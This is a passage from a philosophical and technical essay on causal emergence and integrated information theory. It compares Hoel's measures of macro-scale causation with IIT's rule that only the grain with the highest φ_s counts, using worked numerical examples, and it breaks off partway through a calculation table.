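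Part of this gain arises because a vaguer effect is easier to guarantee. Holding the effect fixed at "being in M next" removes that part. State 1 guarantees this effect, but states 2 and 3 would have brought it about as well. The strength of state 1 is 0.33 with equal micro weights and 0.60 with the macro experiment's weights, both below M's score of 1. The remaining gap comes from the chain itself, whose first three states are interchangeable as causes of staying among them. This gap is a numerical version of Yablo's proportionality principle, and those who reject it, as Shapiro and Sober do, can reject this measure as a guide to what the cause is.

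Normalized EI can also be higher at the coarser scale when the weights at the two levels match. Hoel's example in *Quantifying emergent complexity* has eight states in two groups of four, and he uses the observed distribution at both levels. If each state leads at random to the members of its own group, EI is 1 bit at either level. Normalized EI rises from 1/3 to 1, because the micro description could carry 3 bits and the macro description only 1. Hoel concludes that unnormalized EI misses real cases of macro causation. A critic can answer that the system transmits the same single bit in both descriptions and that only the denominator has changed. They agree on the transition probabilities but disagree about whether causal strength is an amount of information or a proportion of what a description could carry, so the probabilities cannot settle the dispute.

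Agreement among twelve measures therefore provides less support than agreement among twelve independent ones would, because several are the same measure under different names. Pearl's three measures reduce, under certain assumptions, to those of Eells, Lewis and Cheng, and effect information is the logarithm of a ratio that the philosopher Patrick Suppes's account also yields. *Consilience in Causation* treats such rediscoveries as a reason for confidence, and they are some reason to think that people have sufficiency and necessity in mind when they call a cause strong. But once one accepts those two ingredients, gains at the macro level follow without further evidence.

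The test system also made failure unlikely. Its macro description is perfectly reliable and free of degeneracy by design, so any measure that peaks under those conditions and ignores the number of states will be higher for it than for a noisy micro description. Average EI, the measure that failed, depends on the number of states. Comolatti and Hoel do not search across scales, and they list as a limitation that their paper leaves open how to find a system's natural scale.

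Using the maximum to pick out a grain is difficult because the choice of weights can change which grain has the highest EI. For A and B, α has the higher EI if the states within each level are weighted equally, but the four micro states have the higher EI if the weights match across levels, and nothing in the TPM favours either convention.

IIT has a reason for weighting all states equally that causal-emergence research lacks. The theory assesses a system from the system's own intrinsic perspective, and only an observer with records would know how often each state has occurred. From within, the system has a range of possible states, none of them privileged. Hoel notes in *Quantifying emergent complexity* that this justification depends on accepting IIT's postulates, including its analysis of consciousness.

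Even someone who accepts equal weights must first know which states to weight. Weighting the states of A and B equally gives the state 11 a different weight than weighting the states of α equally does. IIT treats each grain as a candidate system with its own units and its own range of states, and applies equal weights within each. A critic like Aaronson would not accept this, because he regards α as a summary of A and B, with no range of states apart from theirs. However, the data processing inequality does not settle the matter for IIT, because φ_s is not a mutual information.

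## Does a system have one best causal scale or several?

Hoel no longer holds that a system has only one causal scale. In 2013 he and his co-authors kept the grouping of states with the highest EI and ignored the others. He revised the theory in a 2025 preprint, *Causal Emergence 2.0*, which was published in January 2026 as *Quantifying emergent complexity*. The new theory counts every scale that makes causal relationships stronger than they are at finer scales. A scale here is a way of grouping a system's states, with the time step fixed.

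Part of Hoel's motive was that complex systems seem to work at several scales at once. A computer has circuits, machine code and an operating system, and searching for one maximum would mean treating all but one as irrelevant. He compares a description at a single scale to a flat slice through a solid object. He also wanted a theory that did not depend on EI and its equal weights, which Aaronson, Eberhardt and Lee had criticized. He also came to find it odd that a macro description could exclude the micro description while only approximating it, as α does in the two-unit system.

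### Scoring a scale

The revised theory starts from sufficiency and necessity, which Comolatti and Hoel found in most measures of causation. Hoel averages each over all the transitions in a system, adds the two averages and subtracts 1, which gives the average of Eells's measure. A score of 1 means that every state always leads to the same next state, and no other state leads there.

He also uses a version based on entropy, in which determinism replaces sufficiency and specificity, defined as 1 minus degeneracy, replaces necessity:

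score = determinism + specificity − 1

This equals normalized EI, so the score itself is not new. Hoel has dropped the factor log₂ n, which raised the scores of descriptions with more states. The table gives the scores for the noisy chain as we merge states 1 and 2 and then add state 3 to the group.

| Description | Determinism | Specificity | Score | Gain | Score from sufficiency and necessity |
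|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.41 | | 0.33 |
| {1,2}, 3, 4 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| {1,2,3}, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 1 |

Hoel calls such a sequence of increasingly coarse groupings a path, and he measures each scale's contribution by how much it adds to the previous scale's score. In the chain, the four states contribute 0.41, the partial merger 0.17 and the full merger 0.42. The two mergers together add 0.59, which is the degree of causal emergence. The 2013 theory would have kept only the full merger.

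This changes Hoel's answer to Kim's exclusion argument. He had previously answered that causation occurs at a single level, possibly a macro one. Now the macro scale adds to the micro scale's contribution instead of replacing it. Because the contributions along a path sum to the final score, he can count them all without counting anything twice.

Hoel still recommends weighting the states equally at each scale, but the gains no longer depend on it. If one carries the micro weights over to the macro states instead, the three scores in the chain become 0.41, 0.51 and 0.81. These gains are smaller, and a critic can again object that only the denominator has changed.

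Dropping log₂ n can also change which scale ranks highest. Suppose the four-state cycle has a little noise, so that each state moves forward with probability 0.98 and backward with probability 0.02. Odd states still always lead to even states, and even states to odd ones. The four-state description has an EI of 1.86 bits and a score of 0.93, while the odd-even description has an EI of 1 bit and a score of 1. A little noise is therefore enough to give the odd-even description the higher score, even though it discards half of the system's information.

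### Which groupings count

In the supplement to *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel checks whether a grouping is dynamically consistent with the micro description by comparing two hypothetical walkers. One starts in a given micro state and moves according to the micro TPM, and the other starts in the corresponding macro state and moves according to the macro TPM. He compares where the two are likely to be over the next five steps, repeats this for every starting state, and discards the grouping if there is any difference. An earlier version of the check, developed with Brennan Klein, compared only the long-run frequencies of the states.

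Six of the 15 ways to group the noisy chain's states pass. Five keep state 4 separate, and the other merges everything into one state. Merging state 4 with only some of the others fails because it combines a state the chain never leaves with one it can leave.

The check matters more in the two-unit system. Besides the four micro states and α, one can describe the system by how many units are on, which gives three states. The units behave alike, so 01 and 10 have exactly the same chances of leading to zero, one or two units being on.

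| Description of A and B | EI (bits) | Score | Passes the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | 0.71 | 0.35 | yes |
| Number of units on | 0.80 | 0.51 | yes |
| α | 0.75 | 0.75 | no |

α has the highest score without the check. The check excludes α because the probability of 00 leading to 11 is 0.0005 lower than that of 01 or 10 doing so, and the number of active units then becomes the best macro description. Groups of states in real systems will rarely behave exactly alike, so hardly any macro scales may pass the strict check.

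After removing the inconsistent groupings, Hoel still has to choose a path through the rest. He ends it at the highest-scoring scale or, if several tie, at the one that merges the fewest states. He takes the longest path there from the micro scale. Searching every grouping is impossible in a large system, so he suggests merging states until the gains become negligible. He also notes that the total gain can be at most 1 minus the micro score, which can be calculated without a search. He thinks large, well-structured systems may always have some macro scale with a score close to 1, in which case a high score would not distinguish them from one another.

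His first worked example has eight states, numbered 0 to 7. States 4 to 7 have identical rows in the TPM, and merging them gives one state that always stays put. The score rises steadily from 0.66 to its maximum of 1 as they merge, and further merging adds nothing. The published scores fit a system in which each of the other four states always leads to its own distinct successor. In such a system, merging states 4 to 7 one at a time adds 0.09, then 0.11, then 0.13.

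### Emergent complexity

Hoel uses the way the gains are spread along a path to measure how many scales a system works at. He divides each step's gain by the total gain, which gives a set of shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and calculates their entropy:

emergent complexity = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The result is 0 if one macro scale accounts for the whole gain, and log₂ L if L steps contribute equally. He leaves out the micro scale's own contribution. The shares in the noisy chain are 0.29 and 0.71, so its emergent complexity is 0.87 bits, out of a maximum of 1.

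Hoel compares two systems that each have eight states in two groups of four. In the simpler system, the members of a group are interchangeable. The micro scale contributes 0.14 of the total score of 0.41, and the final merger into two groups contributes 0.18. Hoel calls this system top-heavy. In the second system, one member of each group behaves differently from the rest, which creates structure at an intermediate scale. The gains peak earlier on the path from the micro scale to two groups, and emergent complexity is 2.56 bits, compared with 1.67 for the simpler system. The preprint gave 2.07 bits for the second system, which was still higher than the simpler system's value.

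It is less clear that emergent complexity counts real levels of organization. The published numbers for the simpler system fit a system with two groups of states that stays in its current group with probability 0.86 and otherwise crosses to the other, landing on a random member in both cases. All pairs of states within a group are therefore equivalent, yet about a third of the total gain is assigned to the five partial mergers before the last one. The noisy chain has the same problem. Merging states 1 and 2 is credited with a gain, although merging 1 with 3 or 2 with 3 would have worked equally well.

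The result also depends on the path chosen. Hoel's figures for the simpler system match a path that takes members from the two groups alternately. A path that merges one whole group before starting on the other is just as long, but the score falls from 0.14 to about 0.12 along the way. The formula has no sensible value when some of the shares are negative. Hoel lists relying on a single chosen path as the theory's main limitation.

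### All the paths at once

Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, avoid choosing a path by considering every possible grouping of a system's states, of which an eight-state system has 4,140. They credit each grouping with its score minus the highest score among all the finer groupings that can be turned into it by merging states. Groupings with a zero or negative difference contribute nothing, and they call the remaining groupings the system's emergent hierarchy.

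Most groupings do not contribute. In an example with six states, the micro score is 0.63. One way of sorting the states into three groups lowers it to 0.13, while another, which pairs them appropriately, raises it to 0.84. In a five-state system with one source state, two states that form a cycle and two sinks (states the system never leaves), only five of the 52 groupings contribute. The grouping into source, cycle and sinks contributes the most.

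Jansma and Hoel classify systems by how the contributions are distributed across scales. The contributions cluster around the coarsest scales in top-heavy systems and around the micro scale in bottom-heavy ones. In other systems, they peak in the middle. Jansma and Hoel also show how to use cycles to build systems with just one contributing macro scale. Suppose eight states form two cycles of four, and at each step the system stays where it is with probability 0.2 or moves along its cycle with probability 0.8. The micro score is 0.76. Merging each cycle into one state raises the score to 1, but merging only one of them lowers it slightly, to 0.75. The intermediate groupings contribute nothing here, unlike in the noisy chain.

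The opposite extreme is a system in which no scale dominates, which Jansma and Hoel call literally scale-free. Their measure of this combines the spread of contributions across levels of coarseness with the differences between groupings at the same level. They applied it to simulated networks that grow one node at a time, with each new node more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. They treated the nodes as states and the links as possible transitions. When this bias was weak, the contributions lay near the micro scale, and when it was strong, they lay near the coarsest scale. The measure peaked close to the bias that produces networks already called scale-free because of their distribution of links. Jansma and Hoel simulated five 40-state networks at each setting and sampled the groupings because there were too many to check. The result is suggestive, but it comes from artificial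 systems.

The new procedure brings back the double counting that the single path avoided. In the noisy chain, five groupings contribute: the original four states (0.41), each of the three ways to merge two of the random states (0.17 each), and the merger of all three random states (0.42). These add up to 1.35, more than the maximum score of 1. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the contributions need not sum to the total, and suggest that a different way of dividing the credit might fix this.

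They also stop checking for dynamical consistency because they found that the check made no significant difference to their results, although they do not show the data. The check makes a considerable difference in the two-unit system, where α contributes only if the check is dropped.

### Other criteria

*An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* lists two ways to find macro scales without EI. One splits information into components, and the other identifies macro variables with dynamics of their own. Marshall and colleagues think the frameworks differ mainly because they have different purposes. Some are meant to find the best description for prediction or explanation, some to compress the system while preserving its dynamics, and some to find a closed level, one that can be followed without reference to lower levels. IIT is meant to identify what a system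 is from its own perspective.

Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and co-authors base their account on synergy, which is information that several parts carry together and none carries alone. Suppose that two units change at random, except that the parity of the number of active units (whether it is odd or even) never changes. The next parity can be predicted from both units together but not from either one alone, so on their account parity is an emergent feature. EI is 1 bit for both the four states and the two parities, so it does not increase when the states are grouped by parity. A feature either passes or fails the test for synergy, and several features of a system could pass, so the test does not identify one scale.

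Hoel objects that this approach relies on mutual information, which depends on how much the system's behaviour varies. If a ring of units that copy one another starts with every unit off, it never changes, and the mutual information is zero, even though each unit fully controls the next. This is a good reason not to infer causation from passive recordings. But EI is itself a mutual information, calculated after setting the states by intervention, and one could split it into components in the same way.

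Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth call a macro variable dynamically independent if, given its own past, the micro system's past does not help predict it. They measure how far a variable departs from this and look for the variables that depart least at each level of coarseness, which gives a set of candidates at different scales. All six consistent groupings of the noisy chain are perfectly independent, including the trivial one with a single state. α does better on this graded measure than on Hoel's check. If one sets the four micro states equally often, knowing the current micro state improves a prediction of α by only about 0.00001 bits.

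The information closure theory of consciousness, which Chang and co-authors proposed in 2020, identifies conscious processes with coarse-grained processes that are closed in this sense but still carry information about their environment. The second condition excludes trivial cases such as a variable that never changes. Closure does not obviously pick out one scale, since a process and a coarser summary of it can both be closed. Hoel objects to closure in general because it identifies valid summaries without showing that they add anything to the system's causal workings. For example, the single-state description of the noisy chain is closed but adds nothing.

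Jiang Zhang and co-authors (2025) measure emergence using dynamical reversibility, which is how close a system's transitions are to being reversible. They calculate the singular values of the TPM, which describe how strongly the transitions preserve different distinctions between states. For a cycle without noise, all the values are 1. For the noisy chain, they are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. Discarding the zeros raises the average to 1, and the increase is the degree of emergence. This method doesn't search through groupings, but it needs a further step to turn the remaining values into groups of states.

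The number of surviving values depends on a threshold. In the slightly noisy cycle, the values are 1, 1, 0.96 and 0.96, so a threshold of 0.95 keeps four and a threshold of 0.97 keeps two. Hoel adapted the method as a shortcut for his own theory and tried it on the two systems with groups of four. In the simpler system, it found one contributing scale, whereas he had credited six steps along his path. This supports the suspicion that the partial mergers in that system are a by-product of how he divides the credit.

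In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) use category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the mappings between them, to describe what such criteria have in common. They treat each description of a system as a category and each coarse-graining as a mapping between categories that preserves how relations combine. They define emergence as occurring when an allowed coarse-graining does more than relabel the description and improves a chosen property, which could be EI, reversibility or something unrelated to causes. In one example, a network has 450 nodes in nine communities. Treating each community as one node makes the network denser and more tightly clustered if the links between communities are sparse, but has the opposite effect if the communities form a ring.

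One of their cases, computational mechanics, is a theory by the physicist James Crutchfield and colleagues that gives a single grouping. It merges two histories whenever they give the same probabilities for the entire future, which produces the coarsest description that loses no predictive information. This merges states 1, 2 and 3 of the noisy chain, but no states of the two-unit system, because all four rows of that system's micro TPM differ. So the best description of A and B has four states if the aim is lossless prediction, three if it is the highest EI, and two if it is the highest score without the consistency check.

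Liu and Zhang conclude that maximizing a property makes the choice of scale less arbitrary but still dependent on the observer. Two investigators who agree on the property and on the allowed groupings will find the same maximum, although several groupings may share it. The mathematics does not determine which property to maximize. A privileged property may still exist, but anyone who claims to have found one needs an argument from outside the framework.

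### Several causal scales and one consciousness

Hoel's revised theory can still produce a single scale. One can take the highest-scoring scale that merges the fewest states, or restore the factor log₂ n and weigh the score against the number of states. In the slightly noisy cycle, the first rule gives the odd/even scale, and the second gives the original four states. One could also choose the scale with the largest contribution of its own. In Hoel's first eight-state example, that is the micro scale, which contributes 0.66, while the highest-scoring scale has five states. Hoel offers his two rules for cases where a single scale is useful "for causal modeling or explanation". The choice therefore depends on the investigator's purpose and cannot be an objective answer about consciousness.

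Jansma and Hoel think that human freedom requires the scale of psychology, or of whatever brain activity underlies consciousness, to be one of the contributing scales. If it is, minds cannot be dismissed as having no causal role. But neurons and minicolumns could both contribute in the same brain, and so could scales that nobody associates with experience. If several scales contribute something irreducible, contributing cannot be what makes one of them the scale of consciousness. Anyone who accepts the revised theory must either allow that one brain supports consciousness at several scales or find another reason to choose among them.

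Marshall and colleagues expect φ_s to have local peaks at many grains in the brain, perhaps including proteins, synapses, neurons and groups of neurons, and they think scientists need these grains to understand how the brain works. But they hold that only the grain with the highest φ_s overall exists from the system's own perspective and accounts for its experience. This claim comes from IIT's exclusion postulate, which has no equivalent in causal emergence.

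## Why does integrated information theory let only one grain count?

IIT bases its rule that only one grain counts on a claim about what experience is like. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, illustrate the claim with someone in a room who sees their legs on the bed. This person does not have a second, simultaneous experience that lacks the colours or the left half of the scene, or one that adds an alarm bell they are not hearing. The experience also flows at one speed. If each moment of it takes in about a tenth of a second, the person has no simultaneous experience whose moments take in a microsecond or an hour. This claim is the exclusion axiom, which Tononi and Koch assume to be self-evident.

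Albantakis and colleagues shorten the axiom to the statement that experience is definite. The matching postulate requires a substrate's borders and grain to be definite too, but it leaves open which grain counts. They choose the grain using the principle of maximal existence, which holds that "what exists is what exists the most". They use φ_s to measure how much a system exists as one thing, so among overlapping candidates, only the one with the highest φ_s exists as a conscious system. In their example of three connected units (here called X, Y and Z), φ_s is 0.17 for X and Y together, 0.13 for all three and 0.06 for X alone. X and Y together are therefore a complex, while X alone and the full trio are not.

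Marshall and colleagues extend the comparison to every grain. Let S be a system of micro or macro units, U^S the micro units it consists of, and φ_s(s) its integrated information in its current state s. S is a complex if, for every other admissible system S′ at any grain,

U^S ∩ U^S′ ≠ ∅ ⇒ φ_s(s) > φ_s(s′)

S must have more integrated information than every system that shares even one micro unit with it. In state 00 of the two-unit system, φ_s is 0.005 for the system of A and B as separate units and 0.788 for the macro unit α, which is on only when both are on. Both descriptions use the same two micro units, and α meets the additional conditions for macro units, so α excludes the pair. One then sets aside the units of the system with the highest φ_s and searches the rest in the same way. Barrett and colleagues describe the result as a tiling of space and time with substrates of consciousness,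 most of which have almost no content.

### Counting causal power once

Tononi and Koch defend the postulate by arguing that we count a difference twice if we say a group of neurons makes it within one complex and again within a second complex that overlaps the first. By the same reasoning, they hold that a mechanism cannot act once over short time steps and again over longer ones. If the coarser effects are more irreducible, the coarser grain excludes the finer one. They cite the 2013 paper by Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi, which turned Kim's exclusion argument against the micro level in the same way.

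This argument supports a limit of one grain per micro unit, but it does not establish which grain to keep. Kim's rule, which always keeps the finest level, counts every cause exactly once. So does a rule that keeps the candidate with the lowest φ_s above zero, and so would any division of the micro units into separate systems with one grain each. The 2013 argument needed the further premise that causation occurs at the level with the strongest causal relations, and the IIT version needs a similar one.

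It is also doubtful that counting two grains counts any cause twice. α being off is just A and B being in one of three states, so someone who credits an effect to α and also to A and B has not named two independent causes, as they would if two people had each fired a fatal shot. This common reply to Kim applies equally well here. Another way to avoid double counting is to divide the credit, as Hoel's revised theory does among the scales along a path. A defender of IIT can answer that existence cannot be divided, since a system either has an experience or does not. But that answer relies on IIT's view of existence, so the ban on double counting cannot rule out all but one grain by itself.

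IIT allows some kinds of sharing. Marshall and colleagues let one complex serve as background for another, so its present state helps set the conditions under which the other operates. They consider this harmless because the background units contribute no causal power to the other complex.

A similar question arises about time. Tononi and Koch infer that successive experiences should come from time windows that do not overlap, because otherwise the same mechanisms would contribute to two experiences at once. The stream of consciousness would then be a series of snapshots, which they think fits some experiments on perception. Marshall and colleagues, however, define a macro unit's state from its last few micro updates, so the state can change with every micro update, and two successive macro states may share most of their updates. Anyone who relies on the double-counting argument has to explain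 why consecutive states may share updates when two complexes may not share units.

### A reason for the grain

Marshall and colleagues also argue that if a substrate is definite, there must be a sufficient reason why it has these units and this grain and not others. They say the reason is that this choice maximizes φ_s, and that the same reason excludes every overlapping alternative. Under this requirement, investigators can't choose a grain by convention or to suit their instruments.

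Other rules also provide a reason for choosing one grain, though. One could always use the finest grain, which is definite and does not depend on an observer. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch rejects this rule in *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?* because of its consequences. She expects a brain described as particles to have less integrated information than its individual neurons, molecules or atoms, in which case each head would contain billions of tiny consciousnesses and no person. This is a good objection, but it appeals to what we already believe about ourselves, and the demand for a sufficient reason does not exclude the rule.

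The case for the maximum therefore depends on the claim that φ_s measures how much something exists. Even if it does, a thing that exists less than its rival would normally still exist. The trio X, Y and Z, at 0.13, would exist slightly less than the pair X and Y, at 0.17. To conclude that the trio does not exist at all, one must add that overlapping systems cannot both exist, which the double-counting argument was supposed to establish. The two arguments are stronger together, since one limits how many overlapping systems can exist and the other requires a principled choice between them. But the maximum itself comes from the principle of maximal existence, which Albantakis and colleagues present as a good explanation, not as a deduction from the axiom.

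The principle also does not specify which quantity to maximize. In 2014, Tononi and Koch compared systems by Φ, the irreducibility of the whole structure of causes and effects that a system specifies. IIT 4.0 compares them by φ_s, then works out the structure of the system with the highest value. Both versions describe their quantity as a measure of how far a system exists in its own right, but the two quantities are not guaranteed to favour the same grain.

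Tononi and Koch point out that many laws of physics are also extremum principles. The principle of least action, for example, picks out the path an object takes from all the paths it might have taken. But physicists accept that principle because it yields equations of motion that they have tested extensively. The comparison shows that a law can reasonably take the form of a maximum, but it does not give evidence for integrated information theory's rule.

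### What the rule is meant to explain

The strongest support for the maximum may be that it explains why two people talking do not form a third mind. They affect each other, so the system containing both brains has some integrated information, and without exclusion IIT would imply that this system is conscious too. Tononi and Koch expect its value to be much lower than the value for either brain, in which case only the two individuals are conscious. For the same reason, they conclude that there is nothing it is like to be the United States. They illustrate this with a simulated network in which each of five small groups has a Φ of 0.19 and the whole network has 0.03, so only the small groups are complexes.

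Mørch adds that exclusion avoids the absurd result that each head contains an enormous number of nearly identical conscious subjects. A brain minus any one neuron is also a highly integrated system, as is a brain minus almost any combination of neurons. Without exclusion, all these overlapping systems could be conscious.

She also uses the rule to explain why people lose consciousness in deep sleep or under anaesthesia even though the brain's integrated information does not fall to zero. It may only have to fall below that of some of the brain's parts, which would then become the complexes instead of the whole brain. Nobody yet knows whether this happens, because nobody can measure Φ precisely enough in a brain.

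The exclusion rule is also meant to account for the coarseness of experience. Tononi and Koch think that the relevant grain for human consciousness is probably neurons over about 100 milliseconds, not molecules over nanoseconds. If so, a difference in the timing of one spike that leaves every neuron's macro state unchanged makes no difference to what the person feels. This explains why we do not notice such details, but it does not require exclusion, because a person's experience could depend on the coarser grain even if something else in the same brain had a separate experience at a finer one.

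These benefits also depend on values that nobody has calculated. Tononi and Koch made their claims about conversations and nations before Marshall and colleagues developed the current method for macro units, and in the two-unit system a coarser grain raises φ_s more than a hundredfold. It seems unlikely that a nation described as a system of people would score higher than a single brain, but the exclusion rule allows it. If the nation did score higher, the people in it would stop being conscious. Tononi and Koch accept the equivalent result for conversations. If a future device linked two brains so closely that their joint value exceeded the value for each, one new mind would replace the two.

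### Can introspection establish exclusion?

The philosopher Tim Bayne criticized IIT's axiomatic method in 2018. Barrett and colleagues defend IIT against several other criticisms, but they concede that exclusion is arguably the one axiom that is not obvious from introspection. They still call it a reasonable assumption.

I can tell by introspection that my experience includes the bed and not the wall behind my head. But I can't rule out another experience taking place in part of my brain, because I would have no access to it. The axiom therefore combines two claims. The first, that each experience has definite content, is plausible and hard to deny. The second, that experiences never overlap in their substrate, is a hypothesis about the world, and the rule that only one grain counts depends on it.

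Similarly, even if a moment of experience seems to last a tenth of a second, it doesn't follow that the underlying units update every tenth of a second. Inferring the units' timescale from the experience relies on IIT's further thesis that every property of an experience corresponds to a property of its cause-effect structure.

Mørch describes a weaker rule that keeps the plausible part. Under this rule, conscious systems could not overlap at the same grain, and a grain could support consciousness only if it had more integrated information than every finer grain. In state 00 of the two-unit system, the pair would be conscious because no grain is finer, and α would be conscious because it has more integrated information than the pair. The weaker rule still rules out most of the many minds that a brain might otherwise contain, and Mørch argues that it does not make the internet or the galaxy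 conscious either. The benefits listed above therefore do not depend on counting only the grain with the absolute maximum.

She considers the change because she wants to reconcile IIT with Russellian panpsychism, the view that consciousness is the inner nature of the matter that physics describes only through its relations. On that view, a carbon brain and a silicon brain should differ in some experience, even if their neurons work identically. IIT implies that they would not differ if the neuron grain is the one that counts, because the other grains have no experience of their own.

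Mørch thinks the weaker rule would make our experiences consist of smaller ones. My experience of a patch that looks uniformly green might then consist of tiny experiences that are not green, so it would be both simple and complex. Many philosophers deny that an experience can differ in this way from how it seems.

### Changes outside the system

In a 2019 paper, Mørch argued that exclusion conflicts with intrinsicality, the axiom that an experience exists for itself. Under exclusion, whether a system is conscious depends on whether an overlapping system has more integrated information, which can depend on matter outside the first system.

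For example, the IIT 4.0 calculation for X and Y holds Z fixed in its present state, so the result does not depend on how Z responds to its inputs. An engineer could therefore change how Z responds, without touching X or Y, and φ_s for the pair would still be 0.17. If the change raised the value for all three from 0.13 to 0.18, X and Y would stop being a complex, and their experience would end even though the way they affect each other had not changed.

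Barrett and colleagues reply that intrinsicality only requires an experience to be independent of any external observer's point of view. It still allows outside matter to influence whether the experience exists. The engineer's change is a physical fact that all observers would agree on, so there is no contradiction.

This removes the formal inconsistency but weakens the idea that consciousness belongs to a system in its own right. Tononi and Koch compare consciousness with mass, which they call an intrinsic property. A stone keeps its mass when it is attached to a heavier stone. Consciousness in IIT is more like being the tallest person in a room, which is just as objective but depends on who else is there.

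Sánchez-Cañizares (2021), in *Formal causation in integrated information theory*, proposes a more radical solution, adding to IIT the Aristotelian idea of a formal cause, the organization that makes some matter one thing of a certain kind. The form then determines what counts as an individual system, and maximal Φ becomes necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. This rejects the claim of Albantakis and colleagues that the postulates are both necessary and sufficient. Integrated information alone would also be unable to fix the grain, because one would need to know which grain has the right kind of form.

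The problem is less serious for grain than for borders. In a world containing only A and B, the pair and α are made of the same matter, so facts about A and B determine which one counts. Outside matter affects the grain only if some larger system that includes that matter scores higher than both.

### Sudden changes and ties

The grain with the highest φ_s can change while the TPM stays the same, because φ_s depends on the system's current state. In state 00, each unit is likely to stay off whatever the other does, so treating A and B as separate makes little difference, and α clearly has the higher φ_s. In state 11, each unit would very probably have turned off if the other had been off. The IIT 4.0 formula then gives a φ_s of 1.67 for A and B as two units and 0.90 for α. If we consider only descriptions with an update grain of one, the substrate consists of one macro unit in state 00 and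 two micro units in state 11.

Here the system at least moves to a very different state, but a tiny change in the TPM can have the same effect. In the published system, when only one unit is on, the other turns on with probability 0.06. The table shows what happens in state 00 if we raise this probability and keep the others fixed.

| Chance of turning on when only the other unit is on | φ_s of A and B as two units | φ_s of α |
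|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.788 |
| 0.71 | 0.763 | 0.784 |
| 0.73 | 0.814 | 0.784 |

Between 0.71 and 0.73, the micro grain overtakes the macro grain. The highest φ_s rises only from 0.784 to 0.814, but the structure that IIT identifies with the experience changes completely. A one-unit complex can specify only one distinction, while a two-unit complex can specify up to three, one for each unit and one for both together.

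Tononi and Koch accept sudden changes of this kind for borders. They argue that if traffic through the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 200 million fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, gradually decreased, a tiny further reduction would at some point split one experience into two, because the value for the whole brain would fall below the values for the hemispheres. They cite split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut these fibres, as evidence that two minds can result. Such patients can show at most what a complete cut does, not that the transition is abrupt.

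When the switch happens in the two-unit system, the units behave almost exactly as before, and only the ranking of two numbers changes. A defender of IIT might compare this to water freezing, since sudden effects of gradual causes are common in nature, but freezing rearranges the molecules and anyone can observe the difference. If a similar switch happened between neurons and minicolumns in a brain, the person's experience could change while their behaviour and reports stayed practically the same. This is not a contradiction, but it makes the claim about grain hard to test, since investigators learn about experience mostly from reports.

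If both values vary smoothly, a gradual change that moves the maximum from one grain to another also passes through a tie. Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, ask what IIT should say if two grains share the highest value. In their example, a large part of the cortex and thalamus at a macro grain ties with a few neurons in the primary visual cortex at a micro grain. They conclude that the problem of grain remains unless there is a principled way to choose between them.

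In IIT 4.0, tied systems that have no units in common can each be a complex. If they all overlap, none of them is a complex, and the next best system that has no equal takes their place. This fits the demand for a sufficient reason, because nothing could justify choosing one tied system over another.

The rule fits less well with the principle of maximal existence. In the two-unit system, the pair and α tie when the probability in the table is just under 0.72, so the rule excludes both. Among the descriptions with an update grain of one, the next best is a macro unit that is on when at least one of A and B is on. Its φ_s is about 0.62, compared with 0.78 for each of the tied systems. The rule would therefore select a candidate that exists less, by IIT's own measure, than the two it excludes. Exact ties should be extremely rare in irregular tissue like the brain, but symmetrical systems with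 identical parts in identical states could produce them often.

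## How does integrated information theory search for the winning grain?

Finding the grain with the highest φ_s requires a formula for φ_s, a rule about which macro units may compete, and a TPM for every system that contains such units. Albantakis and colleagues gave the formula and outlined the rest. Marshall and colleagues gave the full procedure in the paper that introduced the two-unit system of A and B. They call the units at the winning grain intrinsic units. The intrinsic units of one complex may include both single micro units and macro units that span different numbers of micro units and updates.

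### Calculating φ_s

To calculate φ_s, one starts with a candidate system in its current state. All other units in the model are its background, and their states can affect how the candidate behaves. Averaging over the background gives two TPMs, one for effects and one for causes. The effect TPM keeps the background units in their current states. The cause TPM depends on the background's previous state. One infers that state by applying Bayes' rule to the current state of the whole model, starting from the assumption that all previous states were equally likely. A and B have no background, so their effect and cause TPMs are both the table already given.

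The next step is to find the state that the present state does most to bring about. For the present state s and each possible next state e, the intrinsic effect information is

ii_e = p(e|s) × log₂ [ p(e|s) / p(e) ]

where p(e) is the probability of e when all present states are equally likely. The logarithm measures how far s raises the probability of e above chance, and IIT calls it informativeness. The factor in front, selectivity, is how likely e is once the system is in s. The e with the highest value is the system's effect state. The calculation for causes is similar. For each possible previous state c,

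ii_c = p(c|s) × log₂ [ p(s|c) / p(s) ]

and the c with the highest value is the cause state.

Summing ii_e over all next states and averaging over all present states would give EI. IIT keeps a single term because, in the theory, an experience depends on the system's current state. Noise therefore lowers this measure more than it lowers EI. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) describes four deterministic units, each with its own input-output rule, whose intrinsic information is 4 on both the cause and the effect side. If one unit follows its rule with a probability of only 0.6, both values fall to 1.95, whereas EI would fall only to 3.03 bits if the same noise applied in every state. If the fourth unit is noiseless but follows the same rule as the first, two previous states could have led to the present one, and the values are 1.5 for causes and 3 for effects.

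Separate parts could produce high intrinsic information without working as a whole, so one tests the system by dividing it into parts and cutting each part's inputs, outputs, or both. To cut a connection, one replaces it with noise by averaging over the sending unit's states as if they were equally likely. One-way cuts matter because a unit that influences the others but receives nothing back does not belong to the system. Cutting the inputs to that unit changes nothing, so φ_s is 0. For each cut, one repeats the two formulas for the chosen cause and effect states, replacing the chance probability with the probability in the cut system. The lower of the two results is the integrated information for that cut.

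φ_s is the value at the cut that makes the least difference, but "least" needs a correction. A cut through many connections will usually destroy more than a cut through one, so the raw minimum would tend to fall on some single unit at the edge of the system. One therefore divides each loss by the largest loss possible for that cut, which Marshall and colleagues prove is the number of possible connections it severs. This picks out the real fault line in, say, two large clusters joined by a few units. φ_s is then the undivided loss at that cut.

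For A and B in state 00, the calculation runs as follows.

| Step | Effects | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| State with the highest intrinsic information | 00 | 00 |
| Selectivity | 0.903 | 0.335 |
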